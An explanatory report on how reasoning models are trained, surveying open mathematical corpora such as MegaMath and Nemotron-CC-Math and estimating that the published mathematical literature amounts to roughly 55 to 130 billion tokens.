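# Training data for mathematical and scientific reasoning models, and whether the published literature is enough

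## How reasoning models are trained, and what counts as data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI introduced o1, the first model to be called a reasoning model, in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes o1's gains on mathematics and science tests to a new kind of training rather than a much larger training run. Reasoning models learn from web pages, textbooks, research papers, problems with solutions and, increasingly, text written by other models. Whether the published literature of mathematics and science supplies enough text depends partly on the stage of training, because each stage uses data differently.

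One short theorem can illustrate all the stages. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and the fifty odd numbers from 1 to 99 add up to 2,500. The usual proof is by induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if the first n odd numbers sum to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)².

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model can process this theorem, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, and often less in mathematical notation. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released with training data and code. Their tokenizer splits long strings of digits into groups of at most three, so the number 2500 takes at least two tokens. Because tokenizers differ,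 token counts are only roughly comparable between models. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, the text that makes up that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers its developers used for comparison.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over all positions t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Suppose the text so far reads "the sum of the first n odd numbers is n" and the next token is "squared". If the model gave "squared" a probability of one half, the loss, −log₂ P, is 1 bit. With a probability of one in a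 hundred, the loss rises to 6.6 bits and training changes the parameters more.

The K2 Team treats every token as a label for the context before it. On this view, a single document contains thousands of training examples, and a page containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many right ones. The team therefore trained on most of its model-written solutions without checking the final answers, arguing that a failed solution still contains plenty of valid steps and notation. This argument is reasonable for next-token prediction, but it would not carry over to a training stage that scores only the final answer.

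### Pretraining and continued pretraining

In pretraining, by far the largest stage, one item of data is a document. For the odd-number theorem, it might be a textbook page with the statement and the induction proof, a forum thread in which a student asks why the formula works, or a web page that misprints the formula. The model receives a training signal at every token. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet at answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a base model that continues a quiz question with another one, because quiz questions usually come in lists. Given "Find 1 + 3 + … + 99", a base model might well write the next exercise instead of solving this one.

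Continued pretraining uses the same training signal as pretraining but changes the text. An item could be a chapter on induction that a quality filter rated highly, or the theorem recast as an exercise with a long worked solution. Developers often call this stage mid-training when it comes shortly before post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how the stage affects later reinforcement learning, notes that the term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, smaller than pretraining but larger than post-training, that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text.

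Sources disagree somewhat about what mid-training is for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it teaches no new knowledge but instils habits, such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end, that reinforcement learning later amplifies. *OctoThinker* lists wider aims, including extending a model to new subjects and languages, which surely involves knowledge. One result does support the narrower view. According to the *Guide*'s account of the OctoThinker experiments, the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on Qwen, a model family with a lot of reasoning text in its mid-training, and failed entirely on Llama, which lacked such text. If that is right, the text a model has already seen limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it.

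### Supervised fine-tuning

An item for supervised fine-tuning consists of an input question, an expert reasoning trace and a final answer (*Native Reasoning Models*, 2026). For the theorem that the first n odd numbers sum to n², the question could be "What is 1 + 3 + … + 99?" The trace would count (99 + 1)/2 = 50 terms, recall the theorem, perhaps test it on 1 + 3 + 5, and compute 50². The answer is 2,500. A person or a stronger model may write the trace. Training on a stronger model's traces is called distillation.

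The model again learns to predict the next token, but only tokens in the response count, not those in the question. Because this training rewards imitation, it gives no credit for a correct solution that differs from the expert's. For example, one can add the odd numbers from 1 to 99 by pairing 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, which gives 25 pairs that each sum to 100. If the expert trace used the square formula, training still pushes the model toward that formula.

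A document's type no longer identifies the training stage it is used in. The K2 Team joined problems, reasoning traces and answers into plain documents and used them in pretraining, where problem-solving text with explicit reasoning made up nearly 17% of the corpus. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose mid-training also included instruction data and reasoning traces. The order of the stages varies too. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning (on pairs of answers with one marked as better), and then reinforcement learning. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first, then a round of supervised fine-tuning to repair weaknesses found in testing.

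### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Here an item is a problem and a way to check the answer, without a worked solution. For the theorem, it would be the question "What is 1 + 3 + … + 99?" and the answer 2,500, which the model never sees. The model writes its own attempts, a verifier compares each final answer with the stored one, and a training update makes the successful attempts more likely.

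The K2 Team use a common version of the method that scores attempts against one another. For each problem the model produces a group of attempts, 16 in their training for mathematics and science. Attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and the update weights its tokens by an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With 12 right attempts, the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. When all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the group is useless for training, so the K2 Team discard it. They also removed in advance any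 problem that the model already solved in at least seven of eight tries. A current model would solve the odd-number sum every time, so that problem would be removed. Whether a problem counts as usable data at this stage depends on the model as much as on the problem.

The check also limits what can serve as data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only prompts whose answers a program can check unambiguously. The K2 Team were less strict and, for mathematics and science, fell back on another language model as judge, which widens the range of problems but introduces the judge's mistakes. "Prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n²" has no final number to compare, so it needs such a judge, or a proof in a formal language that a computer can check line by line.

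Even a perfect check of the answer does not test the reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* points out that the method reinforces any trace that leads to a correct answer. A model that guesses the pattern from 1, 4, 9, 16 and writes 2,500 earns the same reward as one that proves the formula.

Reinforcement learning also provides little information per token. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning yield a loss at every scored token, whereas reinforcement learning yields one number, often just right or wrong, at the end of an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats this as a key difference between the two ways of training. The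 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the method's success puzzling for the same reason, and mentions the argument that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the base model.

The K2 Team trained one copy of their largest model on office tasks. After training, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came from more reliable success on tasks the model could already solve sometimes, but it also solved some tasks that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. The proportions could differ for mathematics.

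### Computing power for training and for answering

Computing power, or compute, is the other main input, and a simple formula ties it to data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token (the forward pass) and about four to work out the corrections (the backward pass). In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. In a sparse model, only some parameters are active for each token, and P counts only those. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 23.6 billion active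 parameters and 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, needed roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

D counts every token processed, including repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, a model passes over the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer can therefore use more compute without finding more text, though how much the model learns from the repetition is a separate question.

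Developers can also use compute to make training data. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100 towards the model's training, unless the resulting data are public. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate data. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 20,000 tokens long, it generates 320,000 tokens before any update.

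Answering a question takes compute separate from that used in training. It requires only forward passes, about 2 × P operations per token, but it recurs with every question. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they generate so many tokens. Epoch AI found that turning on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, multiplied its output tokens by 10 to 20. Epoch AI also compared that model with its predecessor to separate the benefit of reasoning training from the benefit of longer answers, and estimated that the two contributed about equally. The estimate is rough because it rests on one pair of models and on a guess that the newer one is essentially the older one plus reasoning training. Still, it means that a higher test score is weak evidence for better training data unless the answers are of similar length.

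### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a forecast of AI progress, distinguishes three ways data can fall short, with credit to Herbie Bradley. Two of them are shortages of quantity and quality. When quantity is short, a developer needs more of the same sort of text, such as more textbook pages on elementary sums. When quality is short, the data exercise the right skill at too low a standard, as when a corpus has sketchy or faulty proofs of a theorem instead of careful ones. Filtering out the bad pages improves quality, even though it leaves fewer tokens.

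A gap in coverage means that the data doesn't contain the knowledge or skill at all. Forethought gives the example of a collection of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of how anyone built them. A library of finished proofs can have the same kind of gap, and adding more finished proofs would not fill it. The library may contain many proofs of a theorem but no record of someone working through small cases, or trying a wrong formula and dropping it.

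A collection can be huge and still narrow. The K2 Team started from about 250 million distinct mathematics problems and later worked out that programs had generated over 80% of them from templates. When they looked at the problems with the longest solutions, expecting the hardest, they mostly found requests to factor a large number or test whether it is prime. Such problems made up 4% of the collection but accounted for 59% of the over-long solutions from one of the two models used to write solutions. The team think the collection could be much more varied, but they report that training on it worked well, judging by mathematics benchmarks, so narrow data can evidently still be useful.

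### Three meanings of a sufficient literature

The claim that the published literature is sufficient is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that papers and books supply as many tokens as a training run can usefully absorb. Testing this means counting the tokens in the literature and comparing the total with D in the compute formula.

"Enough" can also mean that the literature contains the needed knowledge, however briefly. One clear page on the odd-number theorem is enough for a human reader, but a model may not learn the theorem well from it, even if the page is correct and complete. Forethought argues that today's systems master a concept from many tutorials, discussions and pieces of code that use it in different settings, and that a handful of papers would not replace them.

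The claim can also mean that the literature contains the reasoning that produced the knowledge. The induction proof omits this reasoning, since it starts from the formula n² and doesn't show how to find it. Some textbooks do show how, with a table of small cases or a picture of a square that grows by L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots. But the K2 Team judged explicit reasoning scarce in natural text generally, and had models write it instead.

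How much this last kind of shortage matters depends on how answers are checked. If a program can check them, a model can generate the missing reasoning through its own attempts, and the literature has to supply only enough material for some of those attempts to succeed. Scoring each attempt costs far more when it requires a laboratory experiment.

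## How much mathematical text goes into pretraining

Most of the mathematical text in open training corpora comes from web pages rather than papers or books. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of the web with more than 300 billion documents. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that less than 1% of it is mathematical. The size of a mathematical corpus therefore depends heavily on how well its builders find mathematical pages and how much of the mathematics they preserve when converting those pages to plain text.

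### Growth from 2022 to 2025

Google trained Minerva, a 2022 model for quantitative problems, on 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and papers from arXiv, the server where mathematicians and physicists post their work. Google did not release the corpus, but several open ones appeared in 2023. OpenWebMath, released in October, had about 14.5 billion tokens of web pages. Proof-Pile-2 combined it with arXiv papers and mathematical code, for a total of 55 billion tokens. MathPile followed in December with 9.5 billion tokens, about 85% of them from arXiv.

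The larger corpora of 2024 relied mainly on the web. In February the Chinese company DeepSeek described a web corpus of 120 billion tokens for its DeepSeekMath model, and in a separate trial found little benefit from arXiv papers. In September Alibaba reported one trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math, a mixture of web pages, code, encyclopedias, books, exam questions and synthetic data. Neither company released its corpus. The best open alternative at the end of the year was probably FineMath, with 34 billion tokens.

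Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to close this gap with *MegaMath*, a corpus of 371.6 billion tokens released in April 2025. It was the largest open collection of English mathematical text at the time. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC-Math, released later that year, has 133 billion tokens.

Adding these figures would overstate the supply, because most of the corpora draw on the same archive and share many pages. The figures also use different units. Zhou and colleagues count 264 billion tokens in the main web part of MegaMath. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, a report on an open model with 3 billion parameters, list it at 231 billion, probably because of a different tokenizer. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier open model from the K2 Team, gives 137 billion words.

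### From web archive to corpus

MegaMath starts from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between 2014 and late 2024. Zhou and colleagues extracted text from the HTML instead of using the archive's ready-made plain text, so that they could control how formulas were converted. They removed adult and gambling sites and kept only pages that a language classifier scored as English.

The next step is to preserve the equations. A web page can store n² with a superscript tag, in MathML (a markup language for formulas), in LaTeX (the typesetting notation of most mathematical papers) or with a special character. Common extraction tools often strip or garble all of these. A page with the theorem about odd numbers might then read "the sum of the first n odd numbers is n2", or lose the formula and stop at "is". Zhou and colleagues first converted these forms to LaTeX inside the HTML, then ran Resiliparse,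 a fast extraction program, over the whole collection.

A classifier then picks out the mathematical pages using fastText, a simple model that scores a page by its words and short word sequences and is fast enough to run on an entire web archive. The team trained the first version to distinguish OpenWebMath pages from random ones. It worked well on a single snapshot but was less accurate across all of them. For the second version, the language model Llama 3.1 70B graded pages from every snapshot for mathematical relevance, and the team added worked solutions to the positive examples. They compared the two versions by training a small model on 5 billion tokens from each version's highest-ranked pages. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 22.4 with the first version and 28.9 with the second.

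Many pages recur from one snapshot to the next, or appear on several sites. Comparing every pair would take far too long, so the team used MinHash, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers called hashes. The method sorts the hashes into r groups of b and treats two pages as duplicates if all the hashes in at least one group match. Let S be the similarity of two pages, meaning the proportion of their combined text fragments that occur in both. The probability p of a match is then

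p = 1 − (1 − Sᵇ)ʳ

Zhou and colleagues chose b = 10 and r = 11. With these values, two pages have about a 1% chance of a match at a similarity of 0.5, 47% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.9, so the method catches near-copies and leaves most pages that only partly overlap in place. The team tried six settings on the 2014 pages. The chosen setting left 26 billion tokens. The most aggressive left 16 billion and the most lenient left 30 billion, and both gave lower test scores.

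Once far fewer pages were left, the team extracted the text from the HTML a second time, using trafilatura, a slower program that removes more menus and other clutter. They then filtered the result again with the improved classifier. Finally, to reduce contamination, they removed documents that shared any run of 13 tokens with one of twelve test sets, which were about 0.01% of the total. This exact matching would miss a reworded test question.

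The finished corpus has 279.0 billion tokens of web text (75%), 28.1 billion of code (8%) and 64.5 billion of synthetic text (17%). The code comes from The Stack v2, a public collection from which a small model selected files with high scores for both mathematical relevance and teaching value. Most of the synthetic text, 50.3 billion tokens, consists of passages that combine formulas with short Python programs, and the team kept only programs that ran without errors. The web total counts some material twice because it includes both 263.9 billion tokens of ordinary pages and 15.1 billion tokens of Web-Pro, a rewritten selection of those pages.

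### What better extraction contributes

To measure the effect of extraction, Zhou and colleagues converted mathematical pages from one 2024 snapshot to text in three ways and trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of each version. The model averaged 11.2 on the five mathematics tests before this training and 22.0 after training on text extracted from the original HTML with trafilatura. Converting the formulas before extraction gave 23.8 with trafilatura and 22.5 with Resiliparse.

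So most of the improvement came from training on mathematical pages. Preserving the equations added 1.8 points, and that gain came from elementary word problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems where intact formulas should matter most, the score fell from 4.3 to 3.9. Neither score is very informative, because a model this small can solve very few competition problems.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They collected the addresses of pages already in OpenWebMath, FineMath, MegaMath and InfiMM-WebMath, rather than searching the archive for new mathematical pages, and fetched the original HTML of about 230 million pages. They opened each page in Lynx, a text-only browser that preserves the layout of equations and code. They then used Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to remove clutter and convert all formulas to LaTeX. After they filtered for quality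 and removed duplicates, 133 billion tokens remained, including 52 billion in the top quality band.

To test the result, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens, and trained it on 300 billion more, 30% of which came from the corpus being tested. The model scored 31.6 on MATH with MegaMath's web pages and 44.2 with Nemotron-CC-Math. The difference was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the scores were 78.2 and 80.1.

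All of these pages were already in earlier corpora, so the 12.6-point gain on MATH must come from some combination of intact formulas, cleaner text and stricter selection, rather than from newly discovered mathematics. The experiment does not separate these three factors, but it shows that much better open corpora could have been built from the existing web.

However, cleaning with a language model can alter the text. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 converted pages with the originals and score them from 0 to 3. Nemotron-CC-Math scored 2.55 for preserving formulas, against 1.85 for MegaMath. For overall faithfulness to the page it scored 2.44, below FineMath's 2.63, because the cleaning model sometimes compressed or reworded the text around the formulas. This could matter in mathematics, where a theorem may become false if one condition is left out.

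### Why 15 billion tokens can beat 264 billion

Zhou and colleagues also trained TinyLlama for 55 billion tokens on each of several corpora. The model averaged 30.0 on the five tests when trained on all of MegaMath's ordinary web pages, 35.6 when trained on the half of those pages that scored highest for quality, and 43.3 when trained on the 15 billion tokens of Web-Pro.

The training budget is part of the explanation. A run of 55 billion tokens covers only about a fifth of the 264 billion in the full set, so the rest goes unused. The same run repeats Web-Pro about 3.6 times, which evidently did not cancel its advantage. The experiment compares the value of an average token from each set, which is what matters when the budget is small. A developer with a budget of trillions of tokens would get through Web-Pro very early in training and might still want the larger set.

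The team also selected pages using a classifier from the FineMath project, which scores each page for educational value. They set a stricter threshold for older pages because these had proved less useful. After the same filtering, a model trained on 5 billion tokens from 2014 pages scored 18.6 on average, compared with 31.9 for pages from 2024. Chatbot-written text cannot account for all of this trend, since the average had already reached 24.6 for pages from 2020.

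Web-Pro also differs from the full set because Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the selected pages to remove noise and put the material in a logical order. Qin and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting with the amount of training text fixed at 500 billion tokens. Rewritten text raised their model's score from 38 to 45 on MATH, but only from 64.1 to 65.4 on GSM8K. The rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning, but it was far larger than the model being trained, so some of the gain may be a form of distillation.

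Rewriting also makes corpus sizes harder to interpret. MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a larger rewritten corpus, has 69 million documents and 79.4 billion tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt version, made because the licence of the original rewriting model, Llama 3.1, might have conflicted with plans for an open release. The rebuild used another model and web snapshots through 2025, and it has more documents (83 million) but fewer tokens (67.4 billion). The average document shrank from about 1,140 tokens to 810.

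"Quality" has a narrow meaning in these comparisons. According to Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the FineMath classifier favours mathematical reasoning and material suited to middle and high schools. Four of the five tests behind the averages are fairly simple word problems. A page that scores well is therefore likely to resemble the tests, while a terse page of graduate mathematics could score badly even if it is correct. Consistent with this, the most common sources in Nemotron-CC-Math, which used the same classifier, are forums, question-and-answer sites and teaching sites. Mathhelpforum.com alone supplies 8.4% of the documents, compared with 1.3% from MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other questions. These corpora may cover school mathematics thoroughly and still leave large gaps at research level.

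### What small models cannot show

Developers compare corpora on small models because a full-size run for each candidate would cost too much. The rankings do not always hold for larger models, as the scores for three corpora show. FineMath-4+, the highest-quality band of FineMath, has about 10 billion tokens.

| Corpus | MATH, 1.1B model | GSM8K, 1.1B model | MATH, 8B model | GSM8K, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
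| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 12.0 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 73.5 |
| FineMath-4+ | 11.4 | 21.1 | 35.8 | 76.0 |
| OpenWebMath | 6.3 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 71.4 |

Web-Pro leads in Zhou and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, while FineMath-4+ leads in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' tests on the larger one. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference. The smaller model was trained on the mathematical corpus alone, while the larger one had already been trained for much longer and was tested with a mix containing 70% other text. OpenWebMath comes last on both, so tests on a small model can probably identify a clearly weaker corpus even if they cannot rank two good ones.

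The tests are also run before post-training. A corpus that adds two points to a base model's score might make a large difference to later reinforcement learning, or no difference. The tests don't include research mathematics, so the results are little help in predicting which corpus would improve it.

### Mathematics in the full training mix

A corpus of several hundred billion tokens is small next to a complete pretraining run. Each developer decides how much of the run it fills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the composition of the training data for their GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Qin and colleagues point out that the makers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek also largely withhold the proportions, even though they let anyone download their models.

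The available figures therefore come from more open projects. Besides K2-V2 and daVinci-LLM, these projects include Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to one trillion parameters, which its developers describe in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), a study of scientific training data, lists the contents of its base corpus. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) document a model called Soofi S in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

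| Model or corpus | Pretraining tokens | Documented share |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 2.0 (2025) | 20 trillion | Mathematics and code together: 32%, rising to 46% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 12.25 trillion | Mathematics 3.0%; papers from all fields 4.4% |
| Data Darwinism base corpus (2026) | 5.37 trillion | Mathematics 9% |
| daVinci-LLM (2026) | 8 trillion | Mathematics, scientific books and papers together: 22%, 33%, 30% and 9% in successive stages |
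| Soofi S (2026) | 27 trillion | Nemotron-CC-Math alone: 1.3% of one phase |

The categories differ too much to rank the models. K2-V2's 3.0% comes to roughly 370 billion tokens, slightly more than the 344 billion that the K2 Team report for all their mathematical corpora, so the run used those corpora about once on average. The figure for Soofi S covers a single source, not the total. Droste and colleagues say they concentrated mathematics, science, code and reasoning data in the second phase of training, along with the best web pages.

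The combined share for Ling 2.0 does not show how much of the text was mathematics. If that share was 32% in the first half of the run and 46% in the second, the model was trained on about 7.8 trillion tokens of mathematics and code. This is about twenty times the size of MegaMath, so most of it must have been code, private or synthetic data, or repeated text. The developers also trained a model with about one billion parameters on more than 1.8 trillion tokens of mathematics alone. That number includes any repeats, but it suggests a collection much larger than the open ones.

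daVinci-LLM has the most detailed breakdown, and it shows how misleading a single percentage can be. The share of mathematics, books and papers falls to 9% in the last stage only because question-and-answer data take up 70% of it. By the developers' estimate, about 80% of those questions concern mathematics and science. If training drew on them in proportion, mathematical and scientific text of every kind made up about 2.7 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens, or a third.

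Much of this third is the same content in different forms, so a training mix's count of scientific tokens can overstate how much science it contains. The pool includes 231 billion tokens of MegaMath web pages and 176 billion tokens of the same pages rewritten. It also includes 215 billion tokens of scientific papers and two versions of those papers with added explanations, of 290 billion and 440 billion tokens.

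Qin and colleagues also found that scores on general knowledge levelled off within the first trillion tokens, while those on code, mathematics and science kept improving. After 4 trillion tokens, they raised the share of mathematics, books and papers from 22% to 33% and slightly increased the share of code. Progress on code, mathematics and science then sped up again. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, also changed at that point, so the new mix may not fully explain the faster progress.

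At 6 trillion tokens, they compared two ways to continue training. Raising the share again, to 35% (13.6% mathematics and 21.4% books and papers), improved results very little. Making question-and-answer data 30% of the mix raised scores on code and science much faster. By the end of training, the model's score on MATH had risen from 22.0 to 62.8.

*K2-V2* reports a similar jump. After pretraining, the model scored 27.8 on MATH and zero on the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. Mid-training then added 2.7 trillion tokens, including model-written solutions to the K2 Team's collection of 250 million problems, and the scores rose to 91.4 and 46.9. The extra training also included code, books and much longer documents, and the AIME score depends on a habit of writing out long solutions as well as on knowledge of mathematics. Still, both projects reached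 much higher scores by adding worked questions than they had with ordinary mathematical text alone.

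## How much mathematics has been published, and how much is free to read

MegaMath, Nemotron-CC-Math and similar corpora consist mostly of ordinary web pages, so their size is a poor guide to how much mathematics exists in papers and books. The most complete count comes from zbMATH Open, a free index that the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe runs with the European Mathematical Society and the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. *An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library* (Deb, Beckenbach and colleagues, 2024) reports that the index covers about 4.9 million publications, the oldest from 1755, and adds about 120,000 records a year.

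Later counts are close to this. Schlitzer (2025), in *zbMATH Open*, gives around 5 million entries and some 200,000 books. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of "nearly five million". It also lists a production figure of 133,975 for zbMATH Open, which is probably the number of entries added that year. If so, growth may have picked up slightly.

No count of published mathematics can be exact. Brennan, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring widespread and equitable access to back issues of mathematics journals*, a report for the International Mathematical Union (IMU), point out that mathematics has no clear border with physics, statistics or computer science, and that journals vary widely in credibility, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. zbMATH Open has dropped several journals that charge authors a fee to publish, after the quality of their papers fell, but it includes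 some preprints that no journal has published.

arXiv holds a smaller and more recent part of the literature, but it has the full text. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, count more than 690,000 mathematics papers there. The snapshot of arXiv records behind *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) has 1.28 million, because it also takes in categories that border on mathematics. Growth explains little of the difference. Brennan and colleagues put new mathematics deposits at just over 38,000 a year, and at that rate another 590,000 papers would take about 15 years to arrive. zbMATH Open has incorporated nearly 800,000 arXiv articles, equal to about a sixth of its entries.

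### Counting theorems

Papers differ greatly in how much mathematics they contain, so some researchers count individual results. Alexander and colleagues built a search engine from 9.2 million statements: 3.3 million lemmas, 2.9 million theorems, 2.1 million propositions and 1.0 million corollaries. They took 99.5% of these from arXiv and the rest from free reference works such as ProofWiki. They extracted an average of nearly 16 statements from each of about 589,000 papers.

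The total depends on the extraction method. Authors mark theorems in LaTeX in many different ways, so the team used three methods. They first converted each paper's source into a tree of commands and searched it for theorems. If that failed, they compiled the paper with an added package that recorded each theorem, and as a last resort they searched the raw source for typical markers. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues), published later in 2026 by the same research group, reports a larger collection of 11.7 million theorem-like statements. It used only papers tagged as mathematics, whereas the earlier index also included other fields, so much of the increase must come from a different method or a broader definition of a statement rather than from new mathematics.

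arXiv opened in 1991, so neither collection covers much earlier work. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Matlas*, searched journals instead. They chose 180 journals that the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite often, and obtained 606,000 papers dating back to 1826. About 435,000 of the papers contained formal statements. Together with 1,900 textbooks, they yielded 8.07 million statements, including definitions.

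The average is at most 13 statements per paper when papers without any are included. At that rate, the 4.9 million publications in zbMATH Open would contain around 60 million statements. The true number could be much lower, because the 180 journals are not typical and many applied papers have no formal theorems. But even five statements per publication would give a total of about 25 million, so each of these collections probably holds only a minority of published theorems.

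### An estimate in tokens

The token count for the literature is a new, rough estimate based mainly on figures from *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 1.8 million arXiv papers from all fields for a training experiment. The cleaned papers came to about 30 billion tokens, or 16,700 each on average. Multiplying that average by 4.9 million publications gives about 80 billion tokens.

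The median was lower, at 11,200 tokens per paper, because a minority of very long papers raise the mean. The mean is normally the right figure for estimating a total, but very long papers may be rarer in the older literature, so the median gives a useful lower estimate of about 55 billion tokens.

| Assumed length of a publication | Tokens each | Total for 4.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Median arXiv paper | 11,200 | 55 billion |
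| 20 pages of 800 tokens | 16,000 | 78 billion |
| Mean arXiv paper | 16,700 | 82 billion |
| 27 pages of 800 tokens | 21,600 | 106 billion |

The two rows based on pages are a check on the others. They assume 800 tokens per page, a guess that allows for 400 to 500 words and the extra tokens that notation needs. Assuming 20 pages per publication gives almost the same total as using the length of the mean arXiv paper. Recent papers may be longer. The French publisher EDP Sciences reports that its six journals with SMAI, the French society for applied mathematics, published 456 articles on more than 12,200 pages in 2025, or about 27 pages each. Six journals are a very small sample, though, and older papers were probably shorter.

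Several omissions affect the estimate. Xu and colleagues removed references, acknowledgements and appendices, and appendices can contain long proofs. They also discarded papers with too few sections or an unusual length, so their averages may leave out the very short notes that zbMATH Open counts as full entries. The sample mixes mathematics with physics and computer science, and differences between these fields could push the estimate either way. It includes only papers from 2006 or later.

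Books are probably the largest omission. The calculation treats each of the 200,000 books as if it were a paper, which gives them only about 3 billion tokens. If a typical book has 300 pages of 800 tokens, they would contain 48 billion. That is likely too high, because some of the books must be conference volumes whose papers have their own entries in the index. Even so, the whole literature could reach about 130 billion tokens. A range of 55 to 130 billion is safer than a single number, and 80 billion is a reasonable central figure for papers.

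### Compared with the web

By this estimate, all the mathematics in zbMATH Open is less than a third the size of MegaMath's 264 billion tokens of web pages, about 60% the size of Nemotron-CC-Math, and 8% of the trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5-Math. The K2-V2 model trained on roughly 370 billion tokens of mathematics, more than four times the central estimate. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of all kinds, and the mathematical literature would be about 0.5% of that.

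The mathematical literature also grows too slowly to supply a developer who needs hundreds of billions of tokens. At 16,700 tokens each, 120,000 new publications add about 2 billion tokens a year.

The mathematical literature is therefore far too small to fill a large training run, and no plausible correction to the estimate would change that. Its content could still be useful, because the web corpora lean towards school mathematics. Adding 80 billion tokens of papers and books to MegaMath would increase its size by about 30%, but could multiply the amount of research mathematics in it.

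A developer can easily obtain only part of the published mathematics. The 690,000 mathematics papers on arXiv would come to about 12 billion tokens at the average length, and the broader set of 1.28 million papers to about 21 billion. Most of them are available as LaTeX source, which keeps the formulas intact. The remaining tens of billions of tokens are scattered across publishers' websites, libraries and printed volumes, and many are behind paywalls.

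### What is free to read

Open access means anyone can read a publication online without paying. It doesn't by itself permit copying or training, and zbMATH Open has found an open licence for only about 5% of its entries.

The index also records which publications have a free version. In its data, 2021 was the first year in which more than half of the documents published were free to read. Some core areas of mathematics had passed half several years earlier through arXiv alone, so the change in 2021 came from fields that had used arXiv less.

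arXiv accounts for most of the growth. The share of publications that are free both on arXiv and from the publisher was around 5% a decade earlier and has since tripled. The share that are free only on arXiv has also risen, though more slowly. By contrast, the share that are free only from the publisher peaked at 18% around 2013 and has fallen slightly since.

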